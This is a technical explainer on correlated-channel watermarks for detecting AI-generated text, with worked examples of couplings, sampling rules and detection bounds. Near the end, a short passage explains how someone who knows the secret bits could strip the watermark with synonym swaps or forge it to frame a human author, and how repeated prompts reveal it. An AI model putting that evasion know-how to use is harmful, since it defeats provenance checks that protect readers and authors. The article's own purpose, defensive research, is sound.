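# Correlated-channel watermarks: detecting AI-generated content with side information and partition bits

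## What a watermark detector needs: tokens, secret randomness and couplings

A watermark for AI-generated text is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that is too faint for a reader to notice but that anyone with a secret key can test for. A correlated-channel watermark produces this pattern from two kinds of random bits. Partition bits label every word the model could write next with a 0 or a 1. Side information supplies one secret bit for each position in the text. When choosing the next word, the software favours those whose label matches the secret bit, while keeping each word exactly as likely as before when averaged over the secret bit. To check a text, a detector recomputes both kinds of bits and counts how often they match.

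In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, given in November 2022, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, hoped a watermark would make it harder to plagiarize, mass-produce propaganda or impersonate someone's writing style. A company could instead store everything its model writes and search the archive. Aaronson objected that such searches might reveal what other customers had been doing, and that they cannot distinguish text that only the model would have written from text with one obvious form, such as a list of the first hundred primes.

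### How a language model picks a token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its vocabulary holds a fixed number m of them, typically 50,000 or more. At each step the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits $l_i$ into probabilities:

$$Q_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}.$$

The result is the next-token distribution Q, which depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. Separate software then draws one token at random from Q and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

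For example, with a vocabulary of four tokens, Q might give "sunny" probability 0.4, "cloudy" 0.3, "wet" 0.2 and "cold" 0.1 after the opening "The weather today is". The sampler can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and write "sunny" if it falls below 0.4, "cloudy" if it falls between 0.4 and 0.7, and so on. Any random number will do, so a watermark can use a secret one.

This works only where Q leaves the next token uncertain. One measure of that uncertainty is the min-entropy bound λ, an upper limit on the probability of the most likely token. The weather example satisfies λ = 0.4 (and any larger bound), so its min-entropy is at least −log₂ 0.4, about 1.3 bits. After "Barack", "Obama" is almost certain, so λ has to be close to 1. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog".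 A person and a machine would finish that sentence identically, and any watermark strong enough to be detected in it would have to make the sentence worse.

### Why the text alone is not enough

The likelihood-ratio test is the standard way to decide which of two known processes produced some data. It divides the probability of the data under one process by its probability under the other. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more true cases. Suppose the watermarked sampler would write "wet" with probability 0.4 given the secret bit at this position, while the ordinary sampler would write it with probability 0.2. The word "wet" then favours the watermark two to one, and the detector multiplies such ratios along the text.

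Both of those numbers come from Q, which the detector does not have. It usually has no access to the model. Even with the model, it would lack the prompt, as Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, and without the prompt it cannot reconstruct the probabilities. The distribution of unwatermarked text is even less certain, because "written by a human" does not specify a single distribution. *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a detector to keep its false alarms rare for every possible distribution of human text.

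If the watermark leaves the probabilities of texts unchanged, a detector that has only the text cannot detect it, even if it knows Q, because each text is as likely with the watermark as without it and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The detector also needs side information S, which is randomness that is correlated with the text and that the sampler and detector can both compute but an outsider cannot. Usually a hash function computes S from the secret key and the last few tokens, and the result looks random to anyone without the key. S takes one of k values, and with k = 2 it behaves like a fair coin. If the key and the words "today is" hash to 1 during generation, the detector gets 1 again when it repeats the calculation later, and it does not need the prompt.

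Detection then becomes a test of independence. The detector receives a pair (X, S) of text and side information and tests whether their joint distribution is the product of the two separate distributions. Text written without the key, whether by a person or an unwatermarked model, is independent of S, while the watermarked sampler produces text that depends on it. *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gave an early formal version of this view, and He and colleagues build their 2026 theory on it.

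This is practical because the distribution of S is known. A fair secret bit that is independent of the text agrees with the written token's label half the time, whatever the author's habits. The false-positive rate, the probability that a detector flags unwatermarked text, can therefore be calculated by treating each agreement as a coin flip. Suppose a detector checks ten tokens and flags the text if it finds at least nine agreements. Of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of agreement, 11 have nine or ten agreements, so the false-positive rate is about 1.1%.

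The coin flips must be independent. A repeated phrase produces the same hash and the same outcome each time, so a human author who keeps writing "Barack Obama" could accumulate agreements by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues propose counting each repeated run of tokens only once.

### Couplings, total variation and distortion

The sampler's side of the problem is to make the token depend on S without disturbing the distribution of either. A joint distribution of two random quantities that leaves each one's own distribution intact is a coupling. Return to the weather example and let the partition bits B put "sunny" and "cloudy" in group 1 and "wet" and "cold" in group 0. The label Y of the emitted token is then 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, while S is a fair coin. Here are two couplings of the same pair:

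| | Independent | Agreeing as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| S = 0, Y = 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| S = 0, Y = 1 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| S = 1, Y = 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| S = 1, Y = 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Probability that S = Y | 0.50 | 0.80 |

In both columns, S is fair and Y is 1 with probability 0.7. The columns differ only in the match rate, which is the probability that the emitted token's label equals the side information.

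The match rate between S and Y cannot exceed 0.80. By a standard theorem, the highest possible match rate is 1 − TV, where the total variation (TV) between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences of their probabilities. For (0.3, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.5), TV is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. If the partition bits had instead grouped "sunny" with "cold" and "cloudy" with "wet", each group would have probability 0.5, TV would be zero, and S and Y could agree every time.

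A watermark is distortion-free if the next-token distribution, averaged over the side information, is still Q. Such a watermark can be detected, although Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) concede in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* that this might at first appear impossible. The simplest demonstration is what Li and colleagues call a baby watermark. It has two tokens, 0 and 1, and the side information is a secret number ζ between 0 and 1. If token 0 has probability 0.7, the sampler writes 0 when ζ is at most 0.7 and writes 1 otherwise. Anyone who doesn't know ζ sees token 0 seven times in ten, as they would without a watermark, but anyone who knows both ζ and Q can predict the token.

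The detector has access to ζ but not to the probability 0.7. For each token w, it computes (2w − 1)(2ζ − 1), which is positive when a high ζ accompanies token 1 or a low ζ accompanies token 0, and adds up the results. For text unrelated to ζ, the average per token is zero. For watermarked text, integrating over ζ gives an average of 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of token 0. That is 0.42 at p = 0.7 and about 0.02 at p = 0.99, so a nearly forced choice adds almost nothing to the sum.

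### The red-green and Gumbel-max watermarks

The best-known early scheme distorts Q. In the red-green watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in January 2023, a hash of the previous token seeds a random number generator that divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The "hard" version never writes a red token, so it cannot write "Obama" after "Barack" when "Obama" is red. The "soft" version adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token before the softmax, which makes green tokens more likely where several choices are good but usually leaves a near-certain token likely. The detector rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and compares the count with the number expected by chance. With lists of equal size and T tokens, it computes z = 2(G − T/2)/√T, where G is the number of green tokens, and a threshold of z > 4 gives a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000.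 In a test with δ = 2 and 200 tokens per text from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the detector caught 98.4% of watermarked texts at this threshold. To see the distortion, consider a vocabulary of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, one of them green at random. With δ = 2, the likelier token's probability rises to 0.985 when it is green and drops to 0.549 when it is red, so its average is 0.77 instead of 0.9.

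Gumbel-max, which Aaronson had outlined in his lecture two months earlier, keeps Q but replaces the random draw. The key and the preceding tokens generate a pseudorandom number $U_w$ between 0 and 1 for every token w in the vocabulary, and the sampler picks the token with the largest $U_w^{1/Q_w}$. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. If their numbers are 0.5 and 0.6, the powers are 0.37 and 0.18, and the more likely token is chosen. If their numbers are 0.5 and 0.9, the powers are 0.37 and 0.70, and the less likely token is chosen. Averaged over random U, each token is chosen with exactly its probability under Q. The chosen token tends to have a large U, so the detector looks up the U of each token in the text and adds up −log(1 − U), which averages 1 per token on unwatermarked text and more on watermarked text. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens gave a reasonable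 signal in OpenAI's prototype. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) later made explicit that the scheme is a coupling of tokens with side information.

Gumbel-max is distortion-free for a single token, but not necessarily for a whole response. When the same few tokens recur, the same numbers U recur with them, and the text can become repetitive. Kuditipudi and colleagues list Gumbel-max, together with red-green, among the watermarks that systematically bias a model's output. *TextSeal* (2026) separates single-token from whole-response non-distortion, and restores the second by switching the watermark off wherever a context has already occurred. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling*, found that text from a sampler with this fix was still more repetitive than text from other watermarks. They attribute this to Gumbel-max leaving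 no randomness in the choice of token once the context and key are fixed.

### From correlated bits to optimized couplings

The correlated channel's sampling rule, for a model that writes single bits, appears in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, February 2024). Christ and Gunn wanted a watermark that no efficient algorithm could detect without the key, however many responses it collected, which is a stricter requirement than freedom from distortion. They built codes whose codewords look random to anyone without the key, and they needed a way to embed a codeword in a text. Their rule preserves the model's probability for each bit of text while making the bit tend to match the corresponding bit of the codeword. This tendency is strongest when the model is evenly split, in which case the text copies the codeword, and it vanishes when the model is certain.

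A few months later, *Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes* (Chao, Sun, Dobriban and Hassani, 2024) adopted the rule and named it the correlated binary sampling channel. The method writes each token as a string of 16 to 18 bits and sends the bits through the channel one at a time, deriving the secret bits from the preceding tokens. If the model gives a bit probability q of being 1, the bit matches its secret bit with probability 1 − |½ − q|. At q = 0.7 this is 0.8, as in the right-hand column of the table above.

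In November 2024, Xie and colleagues developed a similar scheme starting from red-green watermarks. Their sampler chooses the green list when a secret uniform number ζ falls below that list's total probability, and the red list otherwise. It then draws a token from the chosen list using ordinary randomness that isn't part of the key. This preserves Q, and the detector can look for the watermark by checking whether ζ tends to be low at green tokens.

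In *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) no longer convert tokens into bits. They give each whole token one random label and let S take k values instead of two. They then ask which coupling and which way of drawing the labels make detection from a single token most reliable under the worst Q that a given λ allows. The optimal coupling makes S and Y agree as often as possible. They call it the correlated channel and note that Chao and colleagues had used such channels before. The labels have to be random because any fixed division of the vocabulary will sometimes put nearly all of Q's probability into one group, leaving S little influence over the choice of group. In the theory, the labels are public and only S is secret. For actual language models, Tsur and colleagues generate both by hashing, typically from a secret key and some of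 the preceding tokens.

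## How a token is sampled to agree with a secret bit

The correlated channel leaves the model unchanged but replaces the ordinary random draw of each token with a draw that favours one group of tokens. The sampling software needs the next-token distribution Q, after any temperature setting or truncation, as well as random labels and a secret value that the detector can reproduce later.

### The sampling steps

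For each new token, the procedure of Tsur and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Draw the partition bits b, one label $b_x$ for every token x in the vocabulary. With k = 2 the software can toss a fair coin for each token, or shuffle a list that holds equally many 0s and 1s.
2. Draw the side information s. Each of its k values is equally likely, whatever the labels are.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group: $p_y = \sum_{x:\,b_x = y} Q(x)$. These sums are the distribution of the label Y under ordinary sampling.
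4. Build the maximal coupling of Y and S. This is a table of joint probabilities P(y, s) that keeps both distributions intact and makes Y = S as likely as possible.
5. Reweight every token by a factor that depends only on its label:

$$Q(x \mid s, b) = Q(x)\,\frac{P(s \mid b_x)}{P(s)},$$

where $P(s \mid y) = P(y, s)/p_y$ and $P(s) = 1/k$.

6. Sample the token from the reweighted distribution, using ordinary randomness.

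The formula in step 5 is Bayes' rule. If the model first drew a token x from Q and the software then drew S from the coupling's row for the token's label $b_x$, the pair (x, s) would have probability $Q(x)P(s \mid b_x)$. In practice the key fixes s before the token is drawn, so the software conditions on s by dividing by P(s).

Steps 1 and 2 make no use of Q. That is why a detector without the model can repeat them.

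### A worked example

Suppose that after "She poured a cup of" a model gives "tea" probability 0.5, "coffee" 0.3, "water" 0.15 and "milk" 0.05, and that their partition bits are 0, 1, 1 and 0, respectively. Group 0 then has total probability 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, and group 1 has 0.45.

Building the coupling starts with the cells where label and secret bit agree. Each cell gets the smaller of its group's probability and the ½ available for that value of S, which is 0.50 for group 0 and 0.45 for group 1. Group 0's remaining 0.05 goes in the S = 1 column, which is short by exactly that amount.

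| | S = 0 | S = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Y = 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

If s = 0, the factor for tokens labelled 0 is (0.50/0.55)/0.5, about 1.82, and the factor for tokens labelled 1 is zero. If s = 1, the factor for tokens labelled 0 is (0.05/0.55)/0.5, about 0.18, and the factor for tokens labelled 1 is 2.

| Token | Label | Q | If s = 0 | If s = 1 | Average |
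|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0 | 0.50 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.50 |
| coffee | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.30 |
| water | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.15 |
| milk | 0 | 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.009 | 0.05 |

Both reweighted columns add up to 1, and their average is Q. The emitted label always agrees with the secret bit when s = 0 and agrees with probability 0.9 when s = 1, so the overall match rate is 0.95. In text written without the key, labels would agree with the secret bits half the time.

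Tokens that share a label keep their relative odds. "Coffee" is twice as likely as "water" in Q and remains so when s = 1, because both probabilities are multiplied by the same factor. The secret bit therefore influences which group the token comes from, and the model's own probabilities determine the choice within the group.

### The Z-channel

The coupling follows the same rule for any two groups. Let p be the probability of the more likely group. If S indicates that group, the token always comes from it. If S indicates the less likely group, the token comes from that group with probability 2(1 − p) and from the more likely group with probability 2p − 1. In the example, p = 0.55, so these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

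Information theorists call this a Z-channel. One input always arrives intact and the other sometimes flips, so a diagram of the channel has three arrows, which form a Z. The relation is also a Z-channel in the other direction, from token to S. A token from the smaller group always goes with a matching S, while a token from the larger group goes with the wrong S with probability (2p − 1)/(2p), which is 0.05/0.55 in the example.

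The match rate is ½ + (1 − p), where 1 − p is the probability of the smaller group. Chao and colleagues get the same rate for single bits with a different sampling rule.

It is easy to check that no coupling can do better. The event that Y and S both equal j has probability at most $p_j$, because Y equals j no more often than that, and at most 1/k, because the same holds for S. Adding up over all groups,

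$$P(Y = S) \le \sum_j \min\left(p_j, \tfrac1k\right) = 1 - \tfrac12 \sum_j \left|p_j - \tfrac1k\right| = 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_Y, P_S).$$

The middle step uses the identity min(a, b) = ½(a + b − |a − b|). The correlated channel gives every agreeing cell the maximum possible probability, so it attains the bound.

Chen, Wu and colleagues reached the same solution from a different starting point in *Improved Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (February 2025), three months before Tsur and colleagues. They consider one next-token distribution for each value of the secret, and require these distributions to average to Q. The distribution for value i should give group i as much probability as possible. This probability cannot exceed 1. It also cannot exceed $kp_i$, because the average over the k distributions would then exceed $p_i$ even if the others gave the group nothing. The maximum is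 therefore min(1, $kp_i$).

Chen and colleagues compare this with STA-1, an earlier unbiased red-green watermark that draws a token and, if it is red, draws once more and accepts the result. The probability that STA-1 ends on a red token is the square of the red list's total probability. On the four drinks, that is 0.20 if the group of 0.45 is red and 0.30 if the group of 0.55 is. The correlated channel has a mismatch probability of 0.05 on the same division. If the red list's total is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average mismatch is ⅓ for STA-1 and ¼ for the correlated channel. The gap is smaller there because many of those divisions are so lopsided that any coupling would often mismatch.

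### More than two groups

For general k the agreeing cells again receive min($p_j$, 1/k). Some groups have more than 1/k and therefore a surplus, and others fall short. The total surplus equals the total shortfall, and both equal t = TV($P_Y$, $P_S$). One way to place the surplus is to spread it in proportion to the shortfalls:

$$P(Y = i, S = j) = \frac{(p_i - 1/k)(1/k - p_j)}{t}$$

for every group i with a surplus and every group j with a shortfall, and zero in the other off-diagonal cells. If t is zero there is nothing to place.

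In the same drinks example with k = 3, "tea" has label 0, "coffee" has label 1, and "water" and "milk" have label 2. The groups have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the target for each is ⅓. Group 0 has a surplus of 0.167, of which 0.033 covers the shortfall at S = 1 and 0.133 covers the shortfall at S = 2.

| Token | Label | If s = 0 | If s = 1 | If s = 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
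| tea | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| coffee | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 |
| water | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| milk | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The match rate is (1 + 0.9 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.83. This is lower than the 0.95 for two groups, but unwatermarked text now matches only a third of the time instead of half, so the gap between watermarked and unwatermarked text grows from 0.45 to 0.50.

When several groups have a surplus, there is more than one way to fill the off-diagonal cells. The choice doesn't change the match rate or the average distribution, because the diagonal cells and the totals stay the same.

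Software can sample in two stages without using the table. It first selects the group indexed by s with probability min(1, $kp_s$), and otherwise selects one of the surplus groups in proportion to their surpluses. Then it draws a token from the selected group in proportion to Q. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) also samples in stages. It treats each group as a "meta-token" with the summed probability of its members, picks a group, and then repeats the procedure within it.

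Either way, each token requires one extra pass over the vocabulary to sum the probabilities in each group, plus a few arithmetic operations. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, by the same research group, describes the method as simple to implement with little runtime overhead. The two watermarks it introduces need an iterative solver at each token because their couplings have no such closed form.

### Why the partition has to be random

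The match rate depends on how evenly the labels happen to divide the model's probability. Two labels can divide the four drinks in eight ways, not counting swaps of 0 and 1.

| Tokens grouped with "tea" | Group probabilities | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 |
| milk | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.95 |
| water | 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.85 |
| water, milk | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.80 |
| coffee | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.70 |
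| coffee, milk | 0.85 and 0.15 | 0.65 |
| coffee, water | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.55 |
| coffee, water, milk | 1 and 0 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the two groups have equal probability, so S fully determines the group. The token is "tea" when s = 0, and when s = 1 it is "coffee", "water" or "milk" with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In the last row, all four tokens share a label, so S has no influence and the token matches it only by chance. If independent fair coins assign the labels, the eight divisions are equally likely and the match rate averages 0.75. If the labels always put two tokens in each group, only the divisions with match rates of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70 are possible, and they average 0.83.

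A fixed division of the vocabulary fails completely on some distributions, and the designer cannot choose which distributions the model will produce. Tsur and colleagues reject a fixed division because, they argue, it gives a detection probability of 1/k whatever Q is. That claim is too strong, since a fixed division that separates "tea" from the other drinks works perfectly after "She poured a cup of".

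Under a fixed partition, many pairs of tokens share a label, because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and there are only a few labels. Whenever the model is choosing between two tokens with the same label, one group has probability 1 and the watermark is absent. If the pair is "is" and "was", or two common ways to start a line of code, this will happen repeatedly in the same text. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* quantifies the failure for any watermark that scores each pair of token and secret value as 0 or 1. If the most likely token can have a probability of up to λ, with λ at least ½, the average score of watermarked text exceeds that of ordinary text by (1 − λ)d/k in the worst case. Here k is the number of secret values, and d is the smallest number of them on which any two tokens' scores differ. Two tokens with the same label have the same score for every secret value, so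 a fixed partition has d = 0 and a worst-case gap of zero.

Random labels still produce some of these bad divisions, but no pair of tokens gets one every time. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If their labels differ, the groups have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the match rate is 0.6. When the secret bit matches the likelier token's label, that token is certain to be chosen. When it matches the other token's label, the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2. The two cases average to the original 0.9 and 0.1. If the labels are the same, the match rate is 0.5. Fair coin flips give the two tokens different labels half the time, so the match rate averages 0.55, and every pair provides some signal, though a weak one.

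A fixed partition costs detection power, not false alarms: text written without the key still matches with probability 1/k, however the labels came about.

*BiMark* (2025) takes a middle course by using several fixed partitions, each dividing the vocabulary into two equal halves. Two tokens in the same half of one partition can be in different halves of another. At every token, *BiMark* reweights the distribution once per partition, in a direction that depends on a fresh pseudorandom bit.

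### Why every partition leaves the distribution unchanged

The average column of the worked example reproduced Q for one particular set of labels. The same holds for all labels. Fix any b and average the reweighted probability of a token x over the side information:

$$\sum_s P(s)\,Q(x \mid s, b) = \sum_s P(s)\,Q(x)\,\frac{P(s \mid b_x)}{P(s)} = Q(x)\sum_s P(s \mid b_x) = Q(x).$$

The last sum is 1 because the conditional probabilities in any row of the coupling add up to 1.

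It remains to check that the reweighted numbers form a probability distribution for each s. Grouping the tokens by label,

$$\sum_x Q(x \mid s, b) = \frac{1}{P(s)} \sum_y p_y\,P(s \mid y) = \frac{P(s)}{P(s)} = 1.$$

This step requires the coupling's column sums to match the true distribution of S. In the worked example, if the software built the coupling for a fair secret bit but the bit was 1 with probability 0.6, "coffee" would appear with probability 0.36 instead of 0.30.

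Neither calculation relies on the coupling being maximal. Every coupling of Y and S is distortion-free, and the maximal one is the easiest to detect. In the talk *Information-Theoretic Driven Watermarking of Large-Language Models*, Tsur (2025) accordingly said that optimizing over couplings provides zero distortion "for free".

The calculations also hold for any b, whether random or fixed, balanced or badly lopsided, and even if everyone knows it. The token has distribution Q for each b, so it is independent of the labels. An outsider who knows the labels for every position, but not S, sees text with exactly the same distribution as an unwatermarked model's output.

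Tsur and colleagues make this precise with an observer, Charlie, who knows how the watermark works and can see the labels but not the secret. Charlie receives a token that is watermarked with probability ½ and must guess whether it is. The best possible guess is right with probability ½ + ½TV($\bar Q$, Q), where $\bar Q$ is the watermarked distribution averaged over S. Because $\bar Q$ equals Q, Charlie can do no better than guess at random.

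The partition bits spread the risk of a bad division and can be public. The side information, which creates the dependence that the detector tests for, must be secret. With k = 2, only one bit per token needs protection, even though the labels take up m bits.

If the labels are also secret, a separate S is unnecessary. Flipping S and all the labels together leaves the sampling rule unchanged, so the software could set S to 1 at every position and put all the randomness into the labels. "Green" would then mean "labelled 1", as in the red-green watermark, and the secret would be m bits per token instead of one. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* similarly counts the partition as part of the side information, alongside the shared variable that selects a group.

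The result extends from single tokens to whole texts as long as the side information S at each position is independent of all earlier tokens and secrets. The next token, given the text so far, then has distribution Q, and multiplying these probabilities along the text gives every text the same probability it had without the watermark. This satisfies the definition of He and colleagues, who call a watermark distortion-free only if it preserves the distribution of entire texts.

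### If the secret is known or repeats

Averaging over S no longer hides the watermark once S is known. If Charlie knows that s = 0 in the worked example, he can compare Q with a distribution in which "coffee" and "water" never occur. The total variation distance between the two is 0.45, and it is the same when s = 1. Charlie's chance of guessing correctly therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.725, which matches the detector's. Over many tokens, Charlie can run the same test as the detector.

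Knowledge of S also makes tampering easy. Someone who wants to pass off generated text as their own can replace tokens whose labels match the secret with synonyms whose labels do not. Someone who wants to frame a human author can choose matching words until a text the model never wrote passes as watermarked.

Reusing secret bits can expose the watermark even if S stays hidden. The simplest mistake would be to use the same secret bit at every position while publishing fresh labels. If that bit were 0, tokens labelled 0 would appear too often, and anyone could notice by counting them. For repeated choices like the one among the four drinks, with coin-flip labels, about 75% of the chosen tokens would be labelled 0 instead of 50%.

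The theory assumes a new independent key at each step, as Tsur notes in the talk, but real keys depend on earlier tokens. When a context repeats, the secret bit therefore repeats too, and the labels may as well. If a user sends the prompt "She poured a cup of" twenty times, and the key produces the labels of the worked example and s = 0 each time, every answer will be "tea" or "milk". An unwatermarked model would do that with probability 0.55^20, or about 6 in a million, so the user has good reason to suspect a watermark without knowing any part of the key. Across many possible keys the answers would still average to Q, but a deployed system does not draw a new key for each answer.

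Within a single response, reusing the labels and secret bit makes the text more repetitive. If the phrase occurs twice in a story, an unwatermarked model chooses "tea" both times with probability 0.25. With the same labels and secret bit at both places, that probability is ½(0.909² + 0.091²), or about 0.42. The probability that the two drinks match, whether or not they are tea, rises from 0.37 to 0.65. Under Gumbel-max it would be 1. The correlated channel repeats less than Gumbel-max because, like the sampler of Xie and colleagues, it draws the token within a group with ordinary randomness, but it still repeats more than an unwatermarked model.

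*Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) distinguishes three levels of distortion-freeness, which apply to one token, one response, and many responses. A sampling rule that is distortion-free for one token also achieves the two stronger levels if no key repeats during generation. With existing ways of choosing keys, however, a key will inevitably repeat after enough queries.

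*BiMark*, like *TextSeal*, switches the watermark off wherever a context recurs, so a detector that counts those positions adds only noise to its total.

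## How much evidence one token can carry

A single matching token is weak evidence of a watermark, because with two groups half of all unwatermarked tokens match too. Tsur and colleagues measure how weak it is by adding a second player to Charlie's guessing game. Bob, the detector, sees the secret value S as well as the token and the labels. The detection probability $R_d$ is Bob's chance of being right, and the perception probability $R_p$ is Charlie's. With the best possible guesses they score

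$$R_d = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{TV}(Q_{X|S},\,Q)\big], \qquad R_p = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(\bar Q,\,Q),$$

where $Q_{X|S}$ is the watermarked distribution for a given secret value and $\bar Q$ is its average over all secret values. For now, Bob also knows Q. Real detectors don't, so his score is an upper limit on theirs.

In the four-drink example, Bob scores 0.725 and Charlie scores 0.5. Charlie can never score higher than Bob, because averaging over S can cancel differences from Q but not create them.

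False alarms and misses count equally in the game, but they wouldn't in any deployed detector. With a distortion-free watermark, the k watermarked distributions average to Q, so the likelihood ratio for one token is at most k. Bob should therefore never flag a single token if a false alarm is more than k times as bad as a miss.

### The highest possible scores

For a watermark that leaves Q unchanged on average, Tsur and colleagues prove that

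$$R_d \le 1 - \frac{1}{2k},$$

provided the vocabulary has at least k tokens. Their proof picks the most favourable Q as well as the most favourable watermark. Total variation is convex, which means that a blend of two watermarks never scores higher than the same blend of their scores. A convex function reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed region, and at the corners each secret value forces one particular token. If a fraction $q_j$ of the secret values forces token j, then Q gives token j probability $q_j$, and the total variation averages

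$$\sum_j q_j(1-q_j) = 1 - \sum_j q_j^2.$$

This is largest, at 1 − 1/k, when every secret value forces a different token. Bob then recognizes every watermarked token, but he also wrongly flags an ordinary token with probability 1/k, the chance that it matches the forced one. With one secret bit, Bob's chance of being right is at most ¾. When the model is certain of the next token, his chance falls to ½.

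If the watermark may distort Q, the ceiling rises to $1 - Q_{\min}/2$, where $Q_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely token. A watermark reaches this ceiling by writing that token every time. In the example, it would always write "milk", and Bob would be wrong only when the ordinary sampler also wrote "milk", so he would score 0.975. Charlie would score the same, because this watermark doesn't use the secret. Real vocabularies contain tokens with almost no probability, so the ceiling is close to 1, but a watermark that reaches it produces worthless text.

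Between these extremes, a watermark can raise Bob's score if it is allowed to raise Charlie's too. Suppose it outputs "tea" when s = 0 and "milk" when s = 1. Bob's score is then about 0.86, compared with at most 0.75 without distortion. Charlie's score rises from 0.5 to 0.725, because half the answers are now "milk".

Finding the best watermark for a given Q and a given limit on $R_p$ means maximizing a convex function, which is a non-convex problem. Suppose two tokens have probability ½ each. One watermark picks the first token when s = 0 and the second when s = 1, and another does the reverse. Each gives Bob a score of ¾. Choosing between them with a private coin toss gives him only ½, because the token no longer depends on s. Bad solutions therefore lie between good ones, and a search that improves a watermark in small steps can get stuck. Tsur and colleagues computed the trade-off for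 ten tokens with Gurobi, an exact optimization solver. They consider this infeasible in practice because the solver's complexity is too high and the detector would need the model's probabilities.

With one secret bit and no distortion, the problem reduces to dividing the vocabulary into two groups. A token that gains probability when s = 0 must lose the same amount when s = 1, and for each value of s, total gains must equal total losses. If the gaining tokens have total probability 0.7 under Q and the losing tokens 0.3, at most 0.3 can move from one group to the other. The best score is therefore (1 + p)/2, where p is the probability of the smaller group when the vocabulary's probability is split as evenly as possible. Finding the most even split is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. The correlated channel attains the best score whenever its labels happen to produce that split.

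### The score of the match test

A detector without Q can still check whether the token's label equals the secret value, and guess "watermarked" if it does. Half the time the token is watermarked, and the label then matches with probability $1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_Y, P_S)$. In the other half it matches with probability 1/k, and a mismatch is the right answer. Adding the two cases gives

$$R_d = \tfrac12\big(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_Y,P_S)\big) + \tfrac12\Big(1 - \frac1k\Big) = 1 - \frac{1}{2k} - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_Y, P_S).$$

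With two groups, the total variation is ½ − p, where p is the probability of the smaller group, so $R_d = (1+p)/2$. $R_d$ reaches ¾ when the groups are equally likely.

For k = 2, knowing Q would not improve Bob's guess. Under the watermark, every token whose label matches the secret bit becomes more likely, and every other token becomes less likely or stays equally likely. The match test and the likelihood-ratio test therefore agree on every token. The likelihood ratio also measures the strength of the evidence, which is useful when a detector combines many tokens.

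Tsur and colleagues state the formula as Bob's best score for every k, but their proof covers only k = 2. For larger k, the formula gives the score of the match test, which a detector with access to Q can sometimes beat. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, their labels are 0 and 1, and k = 3. When s = 2, neither token can match and the correlated channel always writes the likelier one, so a detector with access to Q should count that token as slight evidence for the watermark. This raises its score from 0.55 to 0.567.

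### The worst distribution for a given λ

The designer of a watermark controls how the labels are drawn but has no control over Q. Tsur and colleagues therefore look for the label-drawing rule that performs best against the least favourable Q:

$$R_d^*(\lambda) = \max_{P_B}\ \min_{Q:\ \max_x Q(x) \le \lambda} \mathbb{E}\big[R_d(Q,B)\big].$$

Here $P_B$ is the distribution of the labels, and the expectation is over labels drawn from it. We can think of Q as chosen by an adversary who knows the rule, chooses before the labels are drawn, and must keep every token's probability at or below λ. Without that limit, the adversary would make one token certain and no watermark would work.

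The adversary chooses Q to make the two groups as unequal as possible on average. For fixed labels, the total variation between $P_Y$ and $P_S$ is convex in Q, and so is its average over labels. No mixture of allowed distributions is therefore worse than the worst of them, so the worst Q is again at a corner of the allowed region. At each corner, as many tokens as fit have probability λ, one more has the remainder, and the rest have zero. With λ = 0.4, two tokens have probability 0.4 and one has 0.2. With λ = 0.8, one token has probability 0.8 and another has 0.2.

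The adversary can exploit a rule that treats some tokens differently from others. If "is" and "was" share a label more often than other pairs do, the adversary can put all the probability on those two tokens. The designer can remove this weakness by randomly shuffling the tokens before applying the rule, which never lowers the worst-case score. The designer then only has to choose the sizes of the groups.

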